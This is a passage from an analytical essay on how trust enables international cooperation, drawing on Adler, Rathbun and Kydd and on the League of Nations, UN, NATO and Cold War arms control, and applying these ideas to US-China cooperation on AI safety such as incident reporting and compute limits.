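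Graef thinks mainstream European leaders have adopted their own civilisational language, in defence of a "European way of life", and that it helps them manage their dependence on Washington. That language may keep the alliance together in public. But two governments can both call themselves Western and mean different things by it, so neither can tell from the word alone what the other feels obliged to do.

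### Scientists and the control of nuclear weapons

A community can cross national borders. Scientists in rival countries may share methods and professional standards, which could let them agree on a danger before their governments do.

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler used nuclear arms control to explain how such agreement can reach governments. He studied an epistemic community, a group of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what should be done about it. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American scientists and strategists developed the idea that nuclear rivals could remain enemies and still have a common interest in making war less likely. These experts disagreed about much else, but they all opposed those who thought only superiority would keep America safe.

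In Adler's account, the American government first took up the experts' ideas for its own political reasons, and some of the experts entered the Kennedy administration. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between scientists, and eventually shaped the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Many experts had come to believe that such defences could encourage an arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them.

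The experts gave the American and Soviet governments a similar understanding of the danger, which made a bargain possible without a shared identity between the two peoples. But this took over a decade and needed politicians willing to act on the experts' advice.

### What the AI scientists agreed

The closest AI equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, leading computer scientists from Canada, the United States and China, started the series in 2023. Chinese and Western researchers have since met five times through the series.

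At the first meeting, participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Later that year, in Venice, they said developers should have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. The Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also proposed an international body that could set standards and, in time, help verify that countries enforced them. In Shanghai in 2025, participants again called for red lines, along with research into systems that are safe by design.

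The London meeting in April 2026 was more specific. The participants warned that terrorists and other non-state actors with few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They asked the United States and China in particular to cooperate on prevention. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) gives the full statement, which recommends:

- tests before release for models with dangerous hacking abilities, under a legal compact and not only voluntary promises;
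- arrangements between countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks;
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, to stop people from making dangerous pathogens.

Rivals can sensibly cooperate on these subjects, since neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. This cooperation also requires less trust than a pause in training would. Screening DNA orders protects a country even if its rival doesn't screen them, but a country that stops training its best model may fall behind if its rival continues.

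Governments have supported similar work more directly. In 2025, Singapore hosted a scientific exchange that produced a list of shared research priorities. The steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University alongside Bengio and Russell. The document's principles cover human oversight and the ability to interrupt a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an assessment that the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy economies) nominated advisers, but the experts controlled the content. The assessment gives governments common evidence without binding them to act on it.

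### Whether governments followed

No government appears to have adopted any of the five IDAIS statements as a whole, but some officials have taken up similar themes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's premier, Li Qiang, who called in July 2025 for a global governance framework with broad consensus. That month China also released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, said it was unclear how the plan would be carried out.

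The newsletter also describes a more direct route into government. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that systems able to improve themselves might escape human control. In September 2026 the United States proposed an incident notification system to China, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The scientists had recommended incident reporting in Venice two years earlier, but this hardly proves that they influenced the proposal, because a summer of AI-driven hacking had given both governments their own reasons to consider such a system.

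*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student research project in Geneva, surveyed experts, who rated researchers and civil society as the most trustworthy groups in AI governance but thought these groups lacked the means to shape decisions. The experts were judging people much like themselves, so their rating of trustworthiness is less informative than their view that these groups have little power.

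Governments also have different priorities from other groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that before a UN dialogue on AI in 2026, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about social instability and threats to Communist Party rule than about human extinction, and that they tend to think rapid AI self-improvement is far away. If Chan is right, the Chinese scientists who attend IDAIS may agree more with their Western colleagues than with Beijing.

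National rivalry can strain the scientific community as well. American and Chinese think tanks and companies held informal talks before the two presidents met in September 2026, and participants found that both sides feared losing control of very powerful systems. Dario Amodei then called in an essay for a slowdown that would preserve America's lead over China, partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Xiao Qian, of a Tsinghua University institute that took part in the talks, told Olcott, Leahy and colleagues (*لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*) that Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed. She said they wanted to work with the United States, but the essay made the room for cooperation seem smaller than they had expected.

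## Trust that others will keep their obligations

Brian Rathbun's theory concerns leaders who expect most people to keep their word, including people unlike themselves. Such leaders could make promises about AI across today's international divisions, and few of these promises would be possible if leaders could trust only peoples they saw as kin. In *Before Hegemony*, Rathbun uses the theory to explain why some American leaders wanted to bind their country to others during and after the two world wars, while colleagues with the same information refused.

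### Why trust may have to come first

The usual account of international organisations, which owes most to Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), is that states set them up because they would gain by cooperating but fear that others will cheat. The organisations monitor members, link one issue to another and give members more to lose by cheating. On this account, states come to trust each other only after the institutions are in place.

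Rathbun objects that states must already have some trust in the other members before they let an organisation limit their choices, because they are vulnerable from the day they join, before the organisation has protected them from anything. The members of the European Union have given up more control than most states ever do. If distrust led states to build strong institutions, these countries should distrust each other more than other states do, but Rathbun thinks they distrust each other less.

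A shared centre for reporting AI incidents would have the same difficulty. Members might learn over time which of them report honestly, but one of them would have to send the first embarrassing report before knowing whether the others would be honest.

The objection is weaker for an institution that requires little of its members at first. Writing in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Rathbun (2012) also accepts that cooperation can deepen trust once an institution exists, creating a virtuous circle that starts with trust.

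### Four kinds of trust

Rathbun takes most of his terms from the political scientist Eric Uslaner.

**Strategic trust** is based on information that a particular partner has an interest in cooperating, so it lasts only as long as that interest.

**Moralistic trust** is the belief that others feel bound to keep their obligations. It is a judgement about their character, so it can last even if their interests change.

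**Generalized trust** is moralistic trust extended to others in general, including those one knows little about. Nobody could gather information on so many people, so Rathbun treats this trust as part of a person's outlook on the world. Two leaders in the same position can therefore have different amounts of it.

**Particularized trust**, the kind that a shared identity produces, is moralistic trust limited to particular others.

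Uslaner distinguishes strategic trust ("A trusts B to do X"), particularized trust ("A trusts B") and generalized trust ("A trusts").

*Anarchical social capital* (2011), a chapter of Rathbun's book on generalized trust, describes this trust as a default that leaders drop when they have specific evidence against a partner. A leader can believe that most governments are honest and still distrust one that has lied before.

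The earlier incident-report example, in which A has to report first, shows how trust could change A's decision. Suppose that B will stay silent if A does, and that A thinks B will report in return with probability p. Reporting then has an expected value of 3p − 2(1 − p) for A, and staying silent has a value of 0, so A does at least as well by reporting if p is 0.4 or more.

A leader who looks only at B's payoffs sees that B gains by staying silent and puts p close to 0. Another leader, who expects most governments to feel bound by their promises, might put p at 0.6 and report. The two could reach these different estimates even if they agreed about the costs, the benefits and everything they know about B.

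### Why a guarantee shows so little

Strategic trust needs evidence, and some kinds of exchange provide far more of it than others. After five years of monthly trade, a country can judge its partner on 60 deliveries. But a defence treaty may last fifty years without an attack that would show whether an ally keeps its word.

Rathbun argues that strategic trust cannot support a general security guarantee, because the members do not regularly give each other benefits from which they could learn who is reliable. They have to rely on diffuse reciprocity, which requires them to believe that others feel an obligation too.

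Such a guarantee exposes a member to several dangers:

- abandonment, when the others fail to help it;
- entrapment, when an ally drags it into a war that does not serve its interests;
- free-riding, when others leave the costs of defence to it;
- exploitation, when states use the organisation's procedures to interfere in a dispute that does not concern them.

Allies can probably learn more in peacetime than Rathbun claims. They can see each other's military budgets, exercises and troop deployments, which are some evidence of whether help would come. But these are signs of preparation, and a well-prepared ally can still decide that a particular war is not worth fighting.

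### Two sets of predictions

Scholars of rational design, who study how states shape institutions to deal with cheating and uncertainty, expect a state to accept binding rules only if other features of the organisation protect it. Rathbun expects trusting leaders to want less protection. He turned the disagreement into hypotheses about four features:

| Feature | What rational design expects of states that join | What Rathbun expects of trusting leaders, compared with distrustful ones |
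|---|---|---|
| Membership | If the rules are binding, a small group that is easier to watch | A larger group |
| Hierarchy | If the rules are binding, a central authority that can enforce them | Less need for such an authority |
| Discretion | If the group is large or has no such authority, a veto or the right to decide case by case | Commitments that bind in advance |
| Exit | If the group is large or has no such authority, easy withdrawal or short terms | Fewer ways out |

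The two theories differ most clearly on membership. Under rational design, a state that wants stricter rules should want fewer members. Rathbun expects the same people to want both strict rules and many members, because they worry less about what the extra members might do.

His prediction about hierarchy is harder to test, because a trusting leader could fit the theory by proposing either a strong organisation or a weak one. Distrustful leaders tend to think that only force will make others comply, but they are also the least willing to put their own country under anyone else's authority. Trusting leaders would accept such an authority more readily but see less need for it.

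### What people do in games

The theory's psychological evidence comes from laboratory games, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. Before a game, researchers measured how participants generally expected others to play, then gave everyone the same choices, payoffs and feedback. Some games had two players, and others had groups that could pay into a common fund or use up a shared resource.

Rathbun reports that people who expected others to cooperate were more cooperative themselves, even in prisoner's dilemmas, and that people who expected others to defect did so themselves even in stag hunts.

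The trusting players began by cooperating and forgave some early defections, but they stopped cooperating if the other player kept defecting. They were also better than distrustful players at judging afterwards what kind of player they had met, and they increased their cooperation much more sharply when they faced someone known to be honest.

These results make it plausible that trust affects cooperation, but they do not show which causes which. People who already plan to cooperate may assume that others will too. The players also risked very little compared with a government that depends on an ally in war.

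### Measuring trust in politicians

Nobody gave Woodrow Wilson a questionnaire before he proposed the League of Nations, so Rathbun had to find other evidence of how trusting politicians were. He used three kinds:

- what they said in speeches, letters and diaries about human nature and other people's honesty;
- how much they feared abandonment, entrapment, free-riding and exploitation;
- how liberal or conservative their voting records in Congress were.

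Rathbun treats conservatism as a rough sign of low generalized trust because political psychologists have linked right-wing views to a stronger sense that the world is dangerous and that others may do harm. He admits that none of his three measures is ideal, but thinks the case is convincing if all three support the same conclusion.

He also compared politicians within one country. Americans who debated a treaty in the same year faced the same geography, enemies and military technology, so none of these could explain why they disagreed.

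### The League of Nations

Wilson, a Democratic president, returned from the Paris peace conference in 1919 with the Covenant, the League's constitution. It required members to submit their disputes to the League before going to war. If a member went to war without doing so, all the others would automatically impose economic sanctions. Members also pledged to help protect any member that was attacked, but they would decide case by case what each would contribute.

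Wilson wanted nearly every country to join, but he saw little need for a central power to enforce the pledge because he thought moral obligations bound states more strongly than legal ones. He acknowledged that the United States would give up some sovereignty and might lose some disputes. He privately told his daughter that "most people are fundamentally good".

Wilson chose binding commitments, a very large membership and weak enforcement, which together gave the United States little protection against unreliable partners. This combination is hard to explain under rational design, because the country was relatively safe behind an ocean and could have looked after itself.

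Wilson's main opponents in the Senate, the Republican leader Henry Cabot Lodge and his allies, accepted that the United States had to take part in world politics but feared that the League would drag it into other countries' wars. They also expected states, including the United States, to abandon their pledges in a crisis. Some preferred an informal group of the wartime allies, with whom Americans shared interests and experience. Lodge did not share Wilson's hopeful view of people, and warned that politicians must deal with human nature "as it is and not as it ought to be".

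Under the four reservations Lodge proposed, the United States would make no advance commitment to defend other League members, could withdraw at any time, and would keep its domestic affairs and its own hemisphere outside the League's authority. Wilson refused to compromise. Republicans insisted on reservations that Democrats would not accept, so the treaty never got the two-thirds majority it needed.

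Rational design explains Lodge's behaviour quite well, since he asked for discretion, the option to leave and a smaller group, but it explains Wilson's much less well. *The open circle* (2011), Rathbun's book chapter on the League, adds that the theory cannot explain why the two sides split, since they had the same interests and information.

To test the pattern across the Senate, Rathbun compared each senator's ideology score with how often the senator supported Wilson's position in 90 votes on the treaty. The correlation was 0.83, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in support that goes along with ideology:

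| Senators | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 69% |
| Democrats | 0.42 | 18% |
| Republicans | 0.18 | 3% |
| Republicans without seven isolationists | 0.49 | 24% |

The overall correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because most Democrats supported a Democratic president and most Republicans opposed him, which would produce a high correlation even if trust had no effect. Within each party the relationship is much weaker. Rathbun has a reason for leaving out the seven isolationists, since historians regard them as different from other Republicans on both domestic and foreign policy. But the correlation rises so much without them that they must have fitted the theory badly.

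Rathbun's scores also come from senators' recorded votes. If those include votes on the League, part of the correlation comes from counting the same votes twice. The letters and speeches are better evidence because they show politicians giving distrust as their reason, sometimes in private.

### The United Nations

*Before Hegemony* describes Democrats and Republicans as more divided than many accounts of the United Nations do. In the conventional view, which Rathbun (2012) sets out in *Squaring the circle*, the Second World War, and Pearl Harbor in particular, convinced both parties that the United States could not stay aloof.

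President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the great powers to police the world, but left most of the planning to the State Department. Its leading planners, Cordell Hull, Leo Pasvolsky and Sumner Welles, admired Wilson. Their first draft in 1943 obliged the new organisation to act against any state that refused to restore the peace. Using force would have required the votes of two-thirds of the council, including three-quarters of its permanent members. The four great powers were to be the permanent members, so the other three could have outvoted the United States on whether to go to war.

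Republicans wanted much less. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, their most influential voice on the subject, doubted that a promise to use force in a future emergency would be more reliable than the consciences of those who made it. But he also opposed an international police force that could have compelled them to keep it. He and his party agreed only to "responsible participation" in an organisation of sovereign states.

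The UN's planners remembered that the Senate had rejected Wilson's League of Nations. To win two-thirds of the Senate, they gave the great powers a veto over the use of force and made the security guarantee less automatic. Hull was disappointed but thought the Charter would fail without the veto. The Senate approved it with only two votes against.

Rathbun argues that American officials began planning the organisation before they had become deeply suspicious of Moscow. In their secret discussions, they focused on making it work better than the League and named no particular country as a likely problem. He uses this evidence to argue against the explanation that they were preparing for a cold war and cared about the veto because of how the Soviet Union would vote.

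When suspicion of Moscow did grow, the Republicans, who distrusted the Soviet Union most, had the strongest reason to deny it a veto. But they also wanted one for the United States. Vandenberg noted the irony that a wider veto made it harder for the organisation to involve America in anything against its will. The general wish to avoid obligations outweighed distrust of the Soviet Union.

The planners' trust shaped their first draft, but the final Charter had to satisfy the least trusting senators. The near-unanimous vote is little evidence of how much the Senate trusted other countries, because the planners had already removed what the sceptics feared.

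### NATO

The disagreement returned when Western Europe asked for American protection. According to *Were the "trusters" right?* (2012), a post by the blogger LFC about another of Rathbun's articles, the Truman administration was willing to guarantee Europe's security before the Europeans could contribute much, because it expected them to reciprocate later. Moderate Republicans wanted the Europeans to prove their commitment first. Conservatives preferred a declaration the United States could make alone. Anderson's *Weapon of Power, Matrix of Management* reports that Senator Robert Taft proposed simply extending the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning to outside powers to stay out of the Americas, to cover Europe.

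Rathbun disagrees with the constructivist account of identity's role in NATO. After studying the American debates over the League and the later commitment to Europe, he concludes that identity was not prominent in them and did not lead individuals to support multilateralism. The League's opponents, not its supporters, preferred to work with a smaller group of similar states.

Rathbun's finding and Hemmer and Katzenstein's comparison of Europe with Asia can both be right, because they explain different things. A sense of kinship with Europeans may help explain why the United States built a multilateral alliance in Europe and not in Asia. It explains less well why Truman and Taft disagreed about Europe, since both were American.

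NATO may not have needed as much trust as this account suggests, because the Europeans had signed their own defence pact in Brussels in 1948, before the American talks began. CEPA's *The Odd Couple* says this reassured Truman that they were not simply relying on the United States. Strategic trust requires this kind of information about particular partners.

The American promise was also weaker than Wilson's. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, officials deliberately loosened it so that the Senate would ratify the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that an attack on an ally would not automatically put the United States at war. Vandenberg, by then a supporter, assured colleagues that the treaty was limited in scope. In a letter quoted by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, he called it a sensible step in the "realistic interest"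 of American security.

Fear of the Soviet Union seems the simplest explanation for his change of mind. In *Closing the circle*, Rathbun (2012) agrees that Soviet provocations in 1948 convinced both parties of the need to act, but argues that the threat does not explain the form the alliance took. This is fair, because Taft's declaration was also a response to Moscow. But it means trust played a smaller part in this case, since the threat brought the two parties together and trust affected what they were willing to sign.

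### Whether it was trust

Conservatism may reflect something other than distrust. A conservative senator might have opposed the League out of attachment to the American constitution or dislike of a rival president. Rathbun's best answer is that the exceptions to the party divide also fit his explanation. In the UN debate, the Republicans who sounded most like Democrats were mainly the party's liberals, and two conservatives who broke with their colleagues also spoke more hopefully about cooperation. He found only one clear counterexample, a conservative who opposed the veto.

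That answer helps, but the choice of cases limits it. A Democratic president proposed each of the three organisations, and Republicans had to decide whether to support him. A better test would include a Republican president asking Democrats to accept a binding commitment. Rathbun also notes that the left may oppose an international economic institution that would hurt its own voters, however much it trusts foreigners.

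American presidents of both parties have also acted alone. Jentleson (2023) lists the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the Dominican Republic in 1965 under Democrats, and Grenada in 1983 under a Republican. He links the American rejection of several treaties in the 1990s partly to the country's unrivalled power, which reduced its need for partners, and partly to domestic opposition that constrained even a supportive president. Rathbun could accept that power affects how much any leader wants to cooperate, since his claim is about differences between leaders in the same position. Even so, trust may matter less than how much a country needs partners.

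According to a related theory, an open international order depends on one state that is powerful enough to maintain the rules and willing to do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this theory to the historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued that the Great Depression lasted so long because Britain was no longer able to lead and the United States was unwilling to. Rathbun's work may help explain why some leaders of a powerful state are willing to maintain the rules and others are not.

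All three cases are American, and other countries may have wanted the same institutions for different reasons. During the planning of the UN, Britain wanted to forbid members from leaving so that the United States would have to stay, though a trusting state might want the same rule. Engelsberg Ideas' *Dumbarton Oaks* describes British planning as mixing moral aims with a calculation about how to keep Britain's position in the world. Rathbun concedes that smaller states may prefer binding guarantees simply because they cannot defend themselves.

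### When the government changes

If a country's commitment to cooperation depends on how trusting its leaders are, an election can weaken it. *Trusters Cooperate, Except When They Don't* (Neack, 2013) concludes from Rathbun's book that American support for multilateralism will come and go depending on who controls the White House.

George W. Bush's presidency was one of Rathbun's reasons for writing *Circles of trust* (2012). He recalls that the new Republican administration withdrew the American signature from the treaty on the International Criminal Court, turned down NATO's offer of help in Afghanistan and invaded Iraq without UN approval.

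Suppose B's present government would reciprocate a report of an AI incident with probability 0.7, its likely successor would do so with probability 0.1, and each has an even chance of holding office in two years. A should then put p at 0.4, the point at which reporting stops being worthwhile. A may completely trust the people who signed the agreement and still hesitate to report because of who might replace them.

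A formal treaty can reduce this problem. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that democracies did not break their alliances more often when a leader with different supporters took office. A change of leaders may therefore affect which new promises a country makes more than whether it keeps old ones. This reassurance is limited, because American threats to abandon allies were common even during the Cold War, according to a Cato Institute (2024) analysis. Pesu and Sinkkonen point out that Europe has always had more to fear from a change of leaders than the United States has, because Europe is more vulnerable if its partner defects.

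### Whether trust invites free-riding

Taft and his colleagues feared that Europeans would let Americans pay for their defence. LFC asks whether they were right, which Rathbun's article does not seem to address. *Were the "trusters" right?* notes that NATO's members kept their own armies and budgets, but that their contributions have caused resentment for much of the alliance's history. It also cites the political scientist Robert Kelly, who called South Korea's defence spending "irresponsibly low" for a country under American protection.

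This objection is serious because an ally that expects protection whatever it spends has less reason to spend. Rathbun's evidence partly answers it, because the trusting players in the laboratory stopped cooperating with people who never cooperated in return. But the United States could not easily do the same. If it wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe for its own benefit, leaving would have hurt it too. A distrustful government with the same interest would also have had trouble making Europeans pay.

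A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that countries with the same values and interests seem more willing to share costs. If so, choosing partners like these may limit free-riding better than treating partners with suspicion. A group could also agree on minimum contributions in advance, but this works only if members can measure what each one contributes.

### Which AI promises resemble a guarantee

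Rathbun's cases concern war, so applying his theory to AI is an inference. The inference seems strongest for promises to warn others of serious incidents or to help after a disaster. Like defence treaties, these promises give members few chances to see who is reliable.

If two sides agreed to pause development, each could watch the other's known data centres, but not hidden sites or small experiments. For the activity they couldn't watch, the pause would resemble a guarantee, since years of apparent compliance might reveal little about what a partner would do when cheating mattered most.

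Limits on computing power look more like trade. If two countries agreed to place new chips at monitored sites, each could count the other's chips every month and stop complying if the numbers were wrong. Strategic trust may be enough for such an agreement, even between governments that think badly of each other.

Generalized trust would help most in starting a broad warning system, in which a government has to report to many others before it knows how they will behave. It could also make members more patient with countries that rarely have warnings to share.

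But the laboratory players could see what others had done and adjust, which a government in a warning system often cannot do. If B hides its incidents and nobody finds out, A will keep trusting B when it should not, and could go on sending it valuable reports while getting nothing back.

Governments also depend on their developers to tell them about incidents, so each government has to trust the other's developers too, or at least the other government's ability to make them report.

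The harm a breach would do also matters. *Anarchical social capital* warns that even generalized trust may not produce cooperation if a betrayal would be severe enough. In the incident example, suppose B could use A's report to attack A's systems, so that A loses 12 units instead of 2 if B betrays it. A would then need p to be at least 0.8. The leader who put p at 0.6 would now keep quiet, despite being no less trusting than before. Even governments that trust each other might want inspectors for limits on the most dangerous systems, which fits Rathbun's suggestion that high trust combined with high vulnerability may lead states to accept a stronger central authority.

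The record of AI diplomacy is a poor test of whether trust follows party lines. The Republican administration that took office in 2025 refused to sign the broad Paris statement and has discussed an alert channel with Beijing, the kind of narrow, bilateral arrangement that Rathbun would expect from less trusting leaders. Britain fits this pattern less well, since a Conservative government invited China to Bletchley and a Labour government refused to sign in Paris. Neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Paris statement required governments to risk much, so a leader could have signed or refused for reasons that had little to do with trust.

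## How one side can move first

A government that trusts its partner too little to make a large commitment can sometimes make a small one and see what happens. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that trustworthy states can use such steps to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

### A small risk before a large one

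In Kydd's model, each state is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and knows its own type but not the other state's. A trustworthy state has stag-hunt payoffs, so it prefers to cooperate if its partner does. An untrustworthy state has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so it prefers to exploit a partner that cooperates.

In the invented race from earlier, a trustworthy state gets 4 if both states hold back and 3 if it races alone. For an untrustworthy state, these two numbers are swapped. Either type gets 2 if both states race and 0 if it holds back alone.

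Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the model's two rounds, which work like this:

1. Each state decides whether to cooperate on something of limited importance, knowing that the other may exploit it.
2. Each sees what the other did and revises its estimate of the other's type.
3. Each decides whether to cooperate on the larger matter.

A state will take the first step if it gives up no more than it gains from being trusted afterwards. The step therefore distinguishes trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones if it requires giving up more than an untrustworthy state would gain, but no more than a trustworthy state would.

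In the race, both types of state gain equally from being trusted. Each gets 4 instead of 2, the trustworthy state by holding back together with its partner and the untrustworthy one by racing alone. Spending money on a lavish summit could not tell them apart, because both would spend the same amount to be trusted. Holding back in the first round can tell them apart, because an untrustworthy state gives up a chance to exploit its partner by doing so, while a trustworthy state never wanted to exploit its partner.

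### How far one step changes a belief

Suppose state B thinks there is a 0.4 chance that state A is trustworthy. The trust threshold in the race was 2/3, so B will not hold back yet. A then takes a first step. If every trustworthy state would take it, and a share m of untrustworthy states would imitate them, B should now believe that A is trustworthy with probability

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6m).

This is at least 2/3 only if m is at most 1/3. Out of 100 states like A, all 40 trustworthy ones would take the step, so at most 20 of the 60 untrustworthy ones can take it too. If half of the untrustworthy states took the step, B's estimate would rise only to 0.57. If all of them did, it would stay at 0.4.

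The step must be harder to imitate when distrust is greater. If B had started at 0.1, no more than one in 18 untrustworthy states could take it. The step is also weaker evidence of trustworthiness if trustworthy states are afraid to take it. If only half of them took it, the share of untrustworthy states that B could tolerate taking it would also halve.

Reassuring B solves half of the problem, because A also has to trust B before it will hold back on the larger matter. In Kydd's model, both states take the small risk at the same time, so each learns about the other. If A moves alone, it has to judge B by how B responds.

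### How large the first step should be

Suppose the first decision is a smaller copy of the second, with every payoff multiplied by α. Each state believes with probability t that the other is trustworthy. Suppose also that trustworthy states hold back in the first round and untrustworthy ones race.

If its partner is also trustworthy, a trustworthy state gains α in the first round by holding back (4α instead of 3α) and 2 in the second (4 instead of 2). If its partner is untrustworthy, it loses 2α. Holding back is worthwhile if

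t(α + 2) ≥ (1 − t)2α, or α ≤ 2t / (2 − 3t).

An untrustworthy state that imitates this gains 2 in the second round if its partner is trustworthy, since it can then race alone. But in the first round it gives up α against a trustworthy partner and 2α against an untrustworthy one. Imitation brings no gain if

tα + (1 − t)2α ≥ 2t, or α ≥ 2t / (2 − t).

The first step works if it satisfies both conditions:

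| Initial trust (t) | Smallest step that deters imitation (α) | Largest step a trustworthy state will risk (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.118 |

With initial trust of 0.4, the first decision can be anything from half as important as the second to equally important. With initial trust of 0.1, it has to be between 10.5% and 11.8% as important.

Kydd concluded that states that only want security can always find suitable signals, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, reply that such signals will nearly always be either too easy to be convincing or too risky to send. The example partly supports both views. A suitable step exists at every level of trust, but when trust is low, the range of suitable steps is so narrow that leaders could easily miss it, especially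 since neither side knows exactly how much the other trusts it.

### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University in Indiana. In each game a computer paired two players at random and assigned each a type, trustworthy or untrustworthy ("benign" or "hostile" in the study). Players knew their own type and the chance (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) that the other player was trustworthy.

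In the second round, a trustworthy player earned a dollar for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. An untrustworthy player earned the reverse. Either type earned 33 cents if both players defected and nothing if exploited. First-round payoffs ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double them. Between rounds, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

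The signals worked in the direction the model predicts. Trustworthy players made up fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round when it was worth least, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes in the first had been moderate.

But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40%. Even when players knew that two-thirds of the others were trustworthy, the rate peaked at 54%. When only one-third were, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes, so initial distrust was a bigger obstacle than Kydd had claimed.

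Many players' pessimism lowered their expected earnings. When trustworthy players could expect to earn more by cooperating in the first round, they still defected 43% of the time. In one such case, the expected earnings were 91 cents for cooperating and 65 cents for defecting. The players who defected in these situations guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

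This resembles the older experiments Rathbun used, in which distrustful players were also worse at judging others. A sensible signal may therefore fail because of who receives it. The students risked only a dollar or so, and Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced policymakers might act more rationally and closer to the model's predictions. But leaders have much more to lose from misplaced trust, which could make them more cautious than the students.

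### Announcing each step in advance

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a practical version of this idea four decades before Kydd's article. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard peace group, that each Cold War move brought a corresponding military reaction, and that the same tendency to respond offered hope of reducing the danger (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, 1961).

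His 1962 book called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes it, one side announces a small conciliatory move and carries it out without waiting for an agreement. If the other side responds in kind, the next moves are larger. Presidents Kennedy and George H. W. Bush used a similar approach with Moscow.

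If a country announces a step, its rival knows what to look for and is less likely to miss the step or mistake it for a routine change. The 1965 article *Unilateral Initiatives* describes a stricter form, in which a country publishes a timetable for reducing its armed forces to a fixed level and helps to develop inspections if its rival wants them. Others could then see if the country missed a date.

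The first moves Osgood proposes are deliberately safe, so in Kydd's terms an untrustworthy state can easily imitate them. It could match several small moves and stop just before a large one. The moves become more informative as they grow, because an untrustworthy state has to give up more each time to keep appearing trustworthy.

*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds that if a state reliably returns cooperation, hostile states have a strong incentive to cooperate with it, so cooperation is weaker evidence of another state's intentions. If the state responds less generously, cooperation becomes a more credible signal, but the two sides lose some cooperation in the meantime.

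Which matters more depends on what a government wants. If B only wants A's incident reports, it can reward each useful one without caring why A sent it. But if B wants to know whether A would keep a promise that nobody can check, reports sent only for the reward are poor evidence.

### Gorbachev and the American response

Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. Trust was very low at the time. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration believed that Moscow had violated every arms agreement it had signed, which made them wary of signing another.

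| Date | Soviet step | American response |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile | Secretary of State George Shultz later said it had impressed some of Gorbachev's severest sceptics |
| 1986–1988 | Raised the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews from 1,000 to 80,000 | The CIA called the change "remarkable" |
| December 1987 | Signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty after making several concessions | Reagan signed too, and the Senate later approved the treaty |
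| May 1988 | Published plans for further political reform | Days later in Moscow, Reagan said he no longer saw the Soviet Union as an evil empire |

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty at the White House on 8 December 1987. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, quotes Reagan as saying that, unlike earlier treaties, it "didn't simply codify the status quo". The Soviet Union eliminated its SS-20 missiles and two older types, and the United States its Pershing II missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. The Senate voted 93–5 in favour, according to NIPP, an American security think tank.

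In his 2005 book, Kydd treated the treaty as the first important costly signal that Moscow wanted security rather than expansion. Gorbachev had included another type of missile in the deal and stopped insisting that the deal depend on limits to American missile defence. Both concessions would have appealed less to a government that still hoped to intimidate Western Europe.

Self-interest explains some of this too. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on defence, so he had good reason to seek an arms deal whatever his feelings about keeping promises. Both sides also gave something up in the treaty, so it is weaker evidence about moving first than the steps Gorbachev had taken before it.

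### Decisions that a rival cannot exploit

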